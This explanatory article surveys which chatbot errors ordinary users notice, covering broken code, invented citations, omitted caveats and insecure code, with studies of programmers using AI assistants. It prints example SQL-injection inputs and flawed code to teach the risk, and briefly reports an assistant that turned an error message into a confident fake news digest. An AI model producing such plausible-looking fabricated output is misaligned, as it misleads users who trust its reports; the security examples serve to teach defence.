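# Which chatbot errors ordinary users can detect, from code that will not run to missing caveats

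## What it means for an ordinary user to detect an error

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and write text or code using large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting likely next words. Their answers sometimes contain errors. Some kinds of error are much easier than others for people without special training to catch, and a single answer can contain both easy and hard ones.

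Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a Python program that looks up customers by name in the shop's database. The program it writes has two faults. It leaves out the line `import sqlite3`, which loads the functions needed to open the database, and it builds the database query by pasting in whatever someone types into the search box. The owner notices the first fault within seconds, because Python stops and prints `NameError: name 'sqlite3' is not defined`. The owner copies the message into the chat, the chatbot adds the line, and a search for Garcia now brings up Garcia's record.

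The query is still open to attack. Anyone who types `' OR '1'='1` into the box gets every customer's record, because the database treats the typed characters as part of the command. Programmers call this SQL injection, and ordinary customer searches don't reveal it. The owner might get a hint of the flaw when someone looks up a customer called O'Brien, since the apostrophe breaks the query and crashes the program, but would probably assume that the program just has trouble with Irish names.

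The owner is an ordinary user, meaning someone who uses a chatbot without expert knowledge of the question and without being told to look for errors. The label depends on the question, so a cardiologist who asks about tax law is an ordinary user too. The missing import is a visible error, which the user encounters in normal use without checking anything. The open query is a latent error, which is found only through a deliberate check, expert knowledge or a later harm.

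Chatbots make other kinds of errors besides these two. The examples below are invented, and each comes with a check that a layperson could reasonably make.

| Error type | Example | A reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that will not run | A program calls a library that it never loads | Run the program |
| Garbled or off-instruction text | The user needs a door lock within a week, and the chatbot recommends one that takes two weeks to arrive | Reread the request |
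| False statement | "Marie Curie won both of her Nobel Prizes in physics" (the second was in chemistry) | Look it up in an encyclopedia |
| Wrong number | A recipe converts 350°F to 157°C (it is 177°C) | Redo the conversion |
| Invented citation | An answer credits a finding to a journal article that nobody wrote | Search for the title |
| Outdated fact | An answer gives last year's passport fee | Open the passport office's page |
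| Omitted caveat | An answer recommends ibuprofen for back pain and leaves out the warning for people on blood thinners | Read the package leaflet |
| Security flaw | A program pastes typed text straight into a database command | Ask a programmer, or run a security scanner |

Some of these types overlap. An outdated fact is a false statement that used to be true, and an invented citation is a false statement that a source exists. Where two labels fit, the narrower one is more useful. The popular word "hallucination" covers several types. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines it as output that appears plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information.

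An omitted caveat is a condition, exception or warning that is missing from an answer and would change what a reader should conclude. It can be only a few characters long. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model corrupt good answers so that they still read smoothly. In one example, the original database command deletes only accounts marked inactive. The corrupted version drops that condition and deletes every account, but the surrounding sentence still describes the command as clearing out the old ones. The model also rated how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot, but these ratings are only guesses, and researchers would have to observe readers to learn which errors they catch.

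### From noticing to reporting

Detecting an error covers four steps. A user may notice that something is wrong, identify the error, act on it (for example, by correcting it or discarding the answer), and report it to the chatbot or to someone else. Some users complete one step but don't go on to the next.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. In the study, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. For each decision, they read a brief with a few firm requirements and then received an answer of about 200 words in three main paragraphs. Two of each person's three answers contained a planted error, which is an error researchers insert to see whether people find it. Each planted error was a recommendation that broke one of the requirements. Among the half of participants who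 got their answers directly, people later said they had noticed or at least suspected a problem in 73% of the faulty answers, and had noticed the specific fault in 50%. They asked for a change to the faulty paragraph in 43% of cases and named the fault in writing in 38%.

The first two figures are less reliable than the others because participants gave them at the end, after the researchers had explained each fault. By then, hindsight made it easy for them to remember a suspicion they never had. Across the whole experiment, people who said they had suspected something left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as people who said they had noticed nothing (92%). This supports the hindsight explanation, though it could also mean that vague suspicions rarely lead to action. People who said they had noticed the fault itself left the paragraph unchanged much less often,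 but still in 24% of cases.

The task also differed somewhat from ordinary use. The instructions did not include the word "error", but participants were told to judge each answer against the requirements, which stayed on the screen. A person planning a real trip may have the requirements only in their head, but also has more to lose, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

Records of real conversations have a different weakness, because they mostly capture the last step. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines an invisible failure as a failed conversation in which the user gives no overt sign of a problem. A user who spots a wrong date and looks up the right one without saying so leaves the same record as a user who believes the wrong date. An invisible failure in this sense can still involve a visible error as defined above. If the shop owner adds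 the missing import by hand and never mentions it, the error was visible, but the conversation counts as an invisible failure.

### What users could find and what they do find

Detectability on checking is how likely a user is to find an error if they make a reasonable check. Detection in ordinary use is how often users find it when nobody has asked them to check. The two can differ greatly, and the standard example is the invented citation. Searching online for an article's title takes less than a minute and often shows whether the article exists, but people seldom make even quicker checks than that.

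For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how far they trusted the answers. Some participants saw one or five numbered citations with each answer and could move the mouse over a number to see the web address behind it. They checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. Of the 197 people in the citation groups, 87 were shown random addresses from other people's questions, so a glance could have exposed the mismatch. Citations still raised trust, even when they were random. Attaching a real web page to the wrong answer is a slightly different fault from inventing an article, but it was if anything easier to check.

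People seem to check references rarely even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine chatbots. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% on every system. Students used ChatGPT's references the most, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is too small to give the exact percentages much weight.

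People who don't open a chatbot's links may still check its answers in other ways. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could question the chatbot further, open the links it supplied or look elsewhere on the web. More participants opened the chatbot's links for zero questions than for any other number of questions, but only 13% consulted no source at all during the task. The most common check was to look at pages they found themselves. This may reveal a false statement, but it is much less useful for detecting an invented citation, because a user can confirm the claim on another page without learning that the cited article does not exist.

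Users may detect an error in one situation and miss the same error in another. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the other half of the participants answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before getting answers. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the group that got answers directly. Both groups could find the same planted errors by comparing the answers with the brief. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, an analysis of conversations with the company's chatbot Claude, found that users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to point out missing context (by 5.2 points) when Claude was producing something like a document or a piece of code. This may be because a polished product looks finished, but people also ask for documents and code in different circumstances from those in which they ask questions.

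### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that users judge to be wrong. A user who rejects every output has a detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that users judge to be wrong.

In an invented example, a user reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. The detection rate is 10/20, or 0.50, and the false alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10. A second user flags half of the answers, as if by tossing a coin, including 10 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. This user's detection rate and false alarm rate are both 0.50. Both users caught 10 errors, but the first flagged 18 answers in total and the second flagged 50.

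Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, turns the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells wrong from right. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Applied to chatbots, it runs as follows. Every answer gives the reader some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong answers than for right ones, and the reader flags an answer when the impression passes a personal threshold. A more suspicious reader has a lower threshold, which raises the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression from wrong answers and the average impression from right ones, in standard deviations:

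d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve at which that proportion of the area lies to the left. For the first user, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.28. For the second user, the two terms are equal, so d′ is zero, which means the user cannot tell wrong answers from right ones.

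The formula separates sensitivity from suspicion only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width. Yes-or-no judgements alone are not enough to check this, so d′ from a chatbot experiment is best treated as a rough summary. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the approach to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs.

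A detection rate can mislead when it is reported without a false alarm rate. In one experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. Counting disagreement as a flag, the detection rate is about 22% and the false alarm rate about 33%, which gives a d′ of roughly −0.33. A reader who saw only the 22% would conclude that participants were too trusting, but they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The experiment deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the result is not an estimate for chatbot answers in general.

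What counts as a flag also matters. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who got answers directly asked for changes to 43% of the faulty paragraphs and 19% of the sound ones, which would give a d′ of about 0.70 if every request counted as a flag. But many of those requests were matters of taste, such as wanting a different hotel. Participants claimed a nonexistent violation in only about 1% of answers.

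Making people warier of chatbots is different from making them better at judging the answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which information about the risks of chatbots lowered trust in them as a source of health information. It did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on chatbots. The experiment measured confidence, not accuracy, so it does not show whether the warnings helped anyone identify a wrong answer.

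Neither the detection rate nor d′ measures severity. The missing import is easy to notice and delays the shop owner by a minute, while the deletion command without its condition is harder to notice and can delete all of a company's accounts. But an error that is hard to notice can also be harmless, such as a wrong page number in a school essay, and an obvious one can be serious, such as a payroll program that crashes halfway through a run and leaves half the staff unpaid.

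## Why some errors are easier to notice than others

People notice an error when it conflicts with something else, such as a rule built into the computer, another sentence in the answer, something the user remembers or a web page. Users see some of these conflicts without any effort but find others only if they look. There are five ways to notice an error, listed here from least to most demanding.

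1. The computer rejects the output. A program stops with an error message, or a link leads to a "page not found" notice. The user only has to try to use what the chatbot supplied.
2. The text is garbled, contradicts itself or ignores the request. The user has to read with some attention, but everything needed to spot the problem is in the conversation.
3. The answer conflicts with what the user knows. Someone who remembers Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in chemistry will catch the false statement about her without looking anything up.
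4. An outside source contradicts the answer. The user has to decide to check, find a good source and believe it over the chatbot.
5. Only a specialist test or a later harm reveals the error. The user has to find an expert or wait for something to go wrong.

The table below uses this scale to predict how often ordinary users will notice each of the eight error types when nobody has asked them to check, from most often to least.

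| Predicted rank | Error type | How it usually comes to light | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code that will not run | The computer rejects it | The program hides its own error messages |
| 2 | Garbled or off-instruction text | The user sees it in the text | A long answer buries the problem |
| 3 | False statement | The user knows better, or an outside source contradicts it | The topic is unfamiliar |
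| 4 | Wrong number | The user knows better, or an outside source contradicts it | A huge error looks absurd |
| 5 | Outdated fact | An outside source contradicts it | Old web pages repeat it |
| 6 | Invented citation | An outside source contradicts it | A dead link exposes it |
| 7 | Omitted caveat | An outside source, a specialist or a later harm reveals it | The user already knows the exception |
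| 8 | Security flaw | A specialist test or a later harm reveals it | A scanner runs automatically |

The middle four are hard to separate, and their order depends on how often the user knows enough to spot the error. People know many scattered facts, so they have some chance of noticing a false statement. They also have a rough sense of size, enough to reject an oven temperature of 1,570°C but not one of 157°C. An outdated fact may match what the user remembers, because the user's knowledge can be out of date too. Hardly anyone outside a field knows which articles exist in it, so the invented citation comes last of the four. If users searched for the title, the invented citation would probably move up to about third place.

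The last two places are also close. The omitted caveat ranks ahead of the security flaw mainly because more people know something about medicines than can read a database query.

### Four older ways of ranking errors

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to tell whether a program behaves correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The paper defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a program's inputs and outputs, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. It compares this with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right.

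- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct.

The shop owner with the missing import relies on what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle. It uses knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault, so nobody has to specify what this particular program should do. The rule "if it runs, it is fine" is close to complete, since correct programs rarely crash and someone who follows it will raise almost no false alarms. But it is far from sound, because many wrong programs run to the end, and the user will miss every error that doesn't cause a crash. Even a crash is not always a fault, because engineers build some systems to find crashes.

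Prose doesn't crash when it is wrong, as code can, so a person has to judge whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues describe an attempt to have online crowd workers judge software outputs. It was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation of the software to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic lacks the equivalent knowledge for judging the answer.

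According to testing theory, some security flaws should rank much higher than they do in the table. Testers often feed random input to a program and watch for crashes, a technique called fuzzing, which exposes many security holes. The name of the shop owner's customer O'Brien accidentally works as a fuzz test when it crashes the program, though the owner probably won't recognise the security flaw behind the crash.

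Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before paying. The quality of an experience good, such as wine, becomes clear on use. With a credence good, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, the buyer may not be able to judge the quality even afterwards. Nelson (1970) introduced the first two categories in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, and Darby and Karni (1973) added the third in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains all three.

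Dulleck and colleagues point out that economists use "credence" in two senses, and each fits a different chatbot error. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can see how well things turn out. This resembles the omitted caveat, because the reader doesn't know which warnings the question called for. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with electricity sold as low-emission. The shop owner who wants a secure program has the same problem.

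Later events may not show whether an expert made an error either. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Conversely, a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything. A person on blood thinners who takes ibuprofen and then has a bleed may likewise never connect the bleed with a warning that the chatbot left out.

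The economists' order ranks errors by when a user can detect them, so it puts the invented citation ahead of code that will not run. A user can look up a citation before relying on it, but discovers the missing import only by running the program. Many users never look citations up, though, so being able to check early helps them little.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding weak points in a product or process, engineers list the possible failures and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A detection rating of 1 means existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure in time, and 10 means they almost certainly won't. In the traditional version, the engineers multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. In an invented example, the missing import might score 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 and the open database query 9 × 4 ×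 9 = 324. The products are only a rough guide, since a failure rated 8 is not necessarily twice as hard to detect as one rated 4.

The detection rating depends on the checks in place as well as on the error. A company that scans all new code for security flaws might give the open query a 2, while a missing medical warning that nobody checks for might get a 9. This would reverse the order of the bottom two rows of the table. A shop owner without a scanner would still give the query a 9 or 10.

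Psychologists have studied the difference between noticing what is there and noticing what is missing. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that were identical except for a small mark on one of them. The birds learned to tell the displays apart when pecking the marked one earned food, but mostly failed when only the unmarked one did. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and later experiments found it in adult humans.

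Omission neglect is the tendency to overlook missing information or give it too little weight. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. People whose diagram left out several major causes should have added the probability of those causes to the category for all other problems, but they added far too little. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake despite their expertise.

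A missing caveat is harder to notice than a false statement because there is no sentence to doubt. The reader has to think of what a full answer would contain and compare the response with it. By this reasoning, a missing caveat is also harder to notice than a security flaw, because the dangerous line of code is at least on the page.

If detection depended only on human psychology, a missing import would also be among the hardest errors to notice, because it is an absence that a person reading the code could easily overlook. Python catches it because it looks up every name the program uses and stops when a name has no definition. No comparable mechanism checks everyday prose for missing warnings.

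### How fluent wording removes cues

People who don't know a subject tend to be vague, hedge or get the terms wrong when they write about it, while exact dates and titles suggest that the writer looked them up. A language model can produce an exact date as easily as a vague one, and its false sentences can read as smoothly as its true ones. Readers who rely on these cues then have little besides the content itself to help them notice an error.

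In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat without knowing which chatbot had written which. Over three rounds, they judged answers to 10 questions about real events, 7 about everyday problems and 6 with a false premise, such as a question about a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. LeChat replied that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025 and described its aims. Gemini described the outcomes of a nonexistent summit in Brussels and cited credible sources that had nothing to do with it.

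The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. When asked about the rights of bus passengers whose trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that Gemini's extra length and many references gave an illusion of validity, which the evaluators did not always criticise. The same preference led them to criticise good answers, as when one evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief to be justified.

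The evaluators overlooked some faults that were visible in the text. One question described a trip to Japan that could take place only in mid-May and mentioned wanting to see the cherry blossom. LeChat suggested three cherry blossom festivals outside those dates and added only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced material like this. To notice it, a reader has to remember the festivals when reaching the last paragraph, which is harder than spotting a garbled sentence. Zheng and colleagues' participants also often overlooked broken requirements, so the second-place ranking in the table is better supported for garbled text than for text that departs from the instructions.

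Other cases are open to dispute. Gemini correctly said that the UNESCO charter didn't exist, then listed related UNESCO work, and no evaluator reported a problem. The researchers counted this as a missed error because the question asked what the charter had changed, but a reader could reasonably find the extra information helpful.

The evaluators were academic researchers on the project team, and they reported being overloaded by the task. The paper lists the small, specialised group as a limitation. The study also did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, so it illustrates the effect of fluency without measuring it.

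A proper measurement would need both right and wrong answers. Take the user from the earlier example, with a detection rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.28. Suppose that polished wording makes every answer, right or wrong, seem less suspicious by half a standard deviation. The detection rate falls to 31% and the false alarm rate to about 4%, but d′ stays at 1.28. The user trusts answers more but can still tell right from wrong equally well. Now suppose that wrong answers used to be worded more clumsily than right ones, and that only the wrong answers become more polished, by the same amount. The detection rate again falls to 31%, but the false alarm rate stays at 10% and d′ drops to 0.78, because the user can no longer rely as much on clumsy wording to spot errors.

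### Loud and silent failures

Engineers who run AI services face a similar problem with their monitoring software. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied gateways, programs that pass an application's requests to models from several AI companies. They call a failure loud if it sets off standard monitoring, such as by causing a crash or an error code. In a silent failure, the system returns a success code and passes every routine health check, but the content of the response is wrong.

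One team found a silent failure while testing its own system. Two processes would read the same conversation history, each add a message and save the result, so the later save erased the other process's message. The system's score for preserving continuity was nearly perfect with 5 conversations running at once but fell to about 28% with 100, even though every request still returned a success code.

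Pandey and Singh argue that records of failures make silent ones look less common than they are. Monitoring detects loud failures, so engineers fix them and they end up in bug reports, while silent ones persist and rarely enter the record. The argument is convincing, but their catalogue, with three loud failures and two silent ones, is too small to show how large the bias is. To be included, a failure needed a public record and a fully understood cause, which would exclude many silent failures however common they were. The category for the model's own behaviour, which includes false statements, is empty.

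The same bias should affect any count of errors based on chatbot users' complaints, including counts from conversation records. But an error that is "silent" in this sense isn't necessarily "latent". If a gateway loses a user's last message and the chatbot answers the wrong question, the user may see the problem at once, even though the monitoring software records a success.

An obvious error can also become hard to notice before it reaches the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error text ended up where the assistant's notes should have been. A language model then turned that text into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. The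 user saw a plausible news item instead of an error message. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

In about 70% of the incidents, a person found the problem by reading the assistant's output and noticing something wrong, such as a shallow digest or a missing report. That person was the system's operator, who knew what the output should look like and set aside time each week to inspect it, so the figure may not reflect how well people in general spot silent failures. It is also not a detection rate, because the collection leaves out failures that automated tests caught early and failures that nobody found.

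### Whether an error has a detectability of its own

The fail-plausible digest points to an objection to any ranking of error types. How easy an error is to notice depends on the user and the setting as well as the error itself. A cardiologist will notice when an answer leaves out a heart warning, but most people would not. A scanner can display a security flaw as a message on the screen. If a chatbot runs its own code and fixes the crashes before it answers, the user never sees errors such as a missing import.

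Evidence from other fields suggests that people's ability to notice errors depends partly on what they know and how the material is presented. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Patients with medical knowledge may be better at recognising unnecessary surgery, though surgeons may also treat colleagues more carefully. Barr and colleagues describe research in which people checking software judged its behaviour faster and more accurately when the test data was readable text than when it was a jumble of characters.

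So the table can't give each error type a fixed detection rate, but it can predict how the types will rank, on average, by how easily the same user notices them in the same setting. Some individual errors won't fit this ranking. For example, a wrong date for a famous event is easier to notice than an obscure contradiction.

How easy an error is to notice also depends on whether the conversation contains enough information to expose it, which is the same for every user. Anyone who can read the language can spot a garbled sentence. But a sentence with last year's passport fee reads exactly like one with this year's, so even a careful user who knows nothing about the fee can only guess whether it's right unless they check.

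This leads to predictions that experiments could test. Subject knowledge should greatly help people notice false statements and omitted caveats, but hardly help them notice that a program has crashed. Encouraging people to check should help more with invented citations than with omitted caveats, because a citation gives them a title to search for. If an answer contains one false statement and lacks one equally important warning, readers should notice the false statement more often than the missing warning.

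## Coding experiments: programs that fail and programs that run but are insecure

Failure to run and security flaws are at opposite ends of the predicted ranking, and one program can have both problems. In several experiments, researchers gave programmers tasks in which security mattered, let some of them use an AI assistant, and examined the resulting code. These participants could read code, so they should have been better at spotting flaws than the shop owner with the customer database.

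### The 2022 experiment

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes the best known of these experiments. The researchers recruited 54 people and analysed the work of 47, after excluding those who failed a screening question or quit. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates. Of the 47, 33 had an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI coding model far weaker than current ones, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the problems were related to security. The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague. The other five were to encrypt text, sign a message, open files from one folder only, add a record to a database, and use the programming language C to write a number with commas. The researchers judged whether each solution worked and, separately, whether it was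 secure.

Participant 1008 had to write a function that signs a message so that the recipient can verify who sent it. Like the shop owner's program, the assistant's code was missing an import. The participant used the error messages to identify the missing library, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them, but it was still insecure.

In this task, the most common fault among people with the assistant was a poor source of random numbers. This type of signature needs a new secret number each time, and an attacker who can guess the number can calculate the signing key. A signature made with a guessable number is still valid, so checking that the function works won't reveal the problem. Only 3% of people with the assistant wrote a secure signing function, compared with 21% of those without it.

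In the folder task, Participant 1004 asked the assistant to refuse any file outside `/safedir`. The assistant wrote a function that refused any path that didn't start with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But a path such as `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes this check and leads out of the folder, because `..` means "go up one level".

For the database task, participants wrote a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. The assistant often pasted the two values straight into the command, roughly like this:

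`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

This adds one student when the name is Ann and the age is 20. But if someone enters the name `Ann', 99), ('Ben` and the age 20, the database adds two students, Ann aged 99 and Ben aged 20. This is SQL injection, as in the shop owner's customer search. The safe method is to send a command with placeholders, `VALUES (?, ?)`, and supply the name and age separately, so the database never treats them as instructions.

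Perry and colleagues' figures for this task are inconsistent. In the 2022 version of the paper, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The text of the final version repeats these numbers, but its detailed results add up to 36% and 21%. The group without the assistant had only 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three.

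The other results also rest on small numbers. In simple comparisons, people with the assistant did significantly worse on several measures of security. When Perry and colleagues controlled for programming experience, security classes and student status, the assistant had no significant effect on any of the five tasks after correction for multiple tests, although the encryption task came close (p = 0.018, where the threshold was 0.01). For all tasks together, p was 0.056. The experiment therefore provides clear examples of people missing latent errors, but only suggestive evidence that the assistant led to more of them.

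### Later experiments

Two other experiments from those years found less harm. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. *A User-Centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2024) studied 25 students and professionals. Code written with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, was more secure for the harder of two problems and no more or less secure for the easier one.

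A newer version of Copilot doubled the share of programs that worked on the harder of two tasks. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete one task with Copilot and the other without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. The harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 solutions worked (45%), compared with 20 of 22 (91%) with it.

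None of the solutions that the researchers reviewed for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew that security would count. In the easier task, all 44 developers left out the check that the server's certificate matches the address the program is connecting to. Without this check, a program can set up an encrypted connection to an impostor. Testing the program with the real server won't reveal the flaw, because the connection will work.

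Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment for *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They asked 159 developers to write a website where people can register, log in and save a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked the 138 working programs for five flaws and gave a point for each one avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from Perry and colleagues' results.

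| Flaw | What an attacker could do | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged requests | Use another website to make a logged-in user's browser send a request | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checks | Enter data that the program should refuse | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Script injection | Run code in other visitors' browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Weak password storage | Recover passwords from a stolen database | 40% | 17% | 20% |
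| SQL injection | Change the commands sent to the database | 21% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are the shares of working programs with each flaw. All of these programs did what the task required, so someone testing them normally would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Developers with Gemini stored passwords more safely and left fewer openings for SQL injection. Gemini also corrected one developer who had the wrong placeholder symbol in a database command. But nearly all the programs in every group were open to forged requests, and only four developers mentioned doing anything to prevent them.

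### Whether people can see the flaws

A developer who writes an insecure program may have noticed the flaw but run out of time or not known how to fix it. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. Developers disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases (12.5%). No reviewed solution was fully secure, so this is roughly a detection rate, and it is low for professionals who knew that security mattered. It is approximate because some solutions never worked and so weren't reviewed for security, and because developers who gave a neutral answer may have had doubts. A false alarm rate can't be calculated without secure solutions.

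Most developers who worked without Copilot also failed to recognise that their solutions were insecure. Security flaws are therefore hard to see even in code people wrote themselves, and the fluency of AI output can't fully explain why developers miss them.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, came closer to studying ordinary use. They watched 14 professional engineers do everyday programming tasks with Gemini, and the instructions didn't mention security. Only two engineers caught a security problem. One saw that the code for editing a profile took the user ID from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack the engineer hadn't considered. All 14 had just talked about security in an interview, so they may have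 been more alert to it than usual.

Experiments with planted errors had similar results. Jost and colleagues describe a study of 30 professionals in which Oh and colleagues sabotaged some participants' assistants. Those participants were more likely to write insecure code. Bappy and colleagues describe a study in which Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT's replies. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as using MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data, but did so less often when they had security guidelines or prompts.

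The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In Perry and colleagues' database task, people with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for people without it. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code, but those with security experience scored slightly lower on average (1.95) than those without it (2.20). Jost and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that the study defined security experience very broadly, from a single course to a degree.

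Asking a chatbot to check its code can reveal more flaws. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it using security best practices. In the easier task, Copilot corrected outdated or unspecified encryption settings in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server check in 42%. In the harder task, it advised developers to protect stored passwords and similar secrets but never mentioned three other protections that every program lacked.

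Some people do notice security flaws, and simply asking the assistant can uncover more. But there is good evidence that even professionals usually miss them in the course of their work. The shop owner could also ask for a security review, but would have no easy way to tell whether the revised program was safe.

### Whether assistants make people more confident

Assistants may also make people more confident that their code is secure. Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure on average than people without it. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. But according to the detailed results, only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption, so the 2.0 average means little.

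Within the assistant group, people whose solutions were insecure trusted the assistant more than people with secure solutions did. In the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for people with insecure solutions and 1.5 for those with secure ones. People may have accepted insecure code because they trusted the assistant, but those who understood security may also have been warier of the assistant and better at the task.

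Mousavi and colleagues' results don't support the claim. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on whether developers agreed that they had solved the task securely. Across the two tasks, they agreed in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. They disagreed in 3 cases with Copilot and 8 without, and were neutral in the rest.

In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers rated the security of their programs at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, probably on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't report a significance test for these small differences. The programs written with Gemini were also slightly more secure on average, so their slightly higher ratings weren't necessarily overconfident. All three groups rated their programs higher on whether they worked (6.32 to 6.80) than on security, so they had some sense that a working program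 might not be secure.

The evidence that assistants increase programmers' confidence is weak. It comes mainly from one experiment with a small comparison group and a 2022 model, and the two experiments from 2026 don't confirm the effect. They do suggest that programmers overrate the security of their code whether or not they use an assistant.

### How often working code is insecure

Researchers measure how often AI models write insecure code by running two sets of tests. Functional tests check that a program does its job, and security tests attack it.

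*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the program should do and never mention security. Six leading coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code on their own, passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16% to 25%. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, passed the functional tests on 89% of the tasks and both sets on 25%, so more than 70% of its working programs were insecure.

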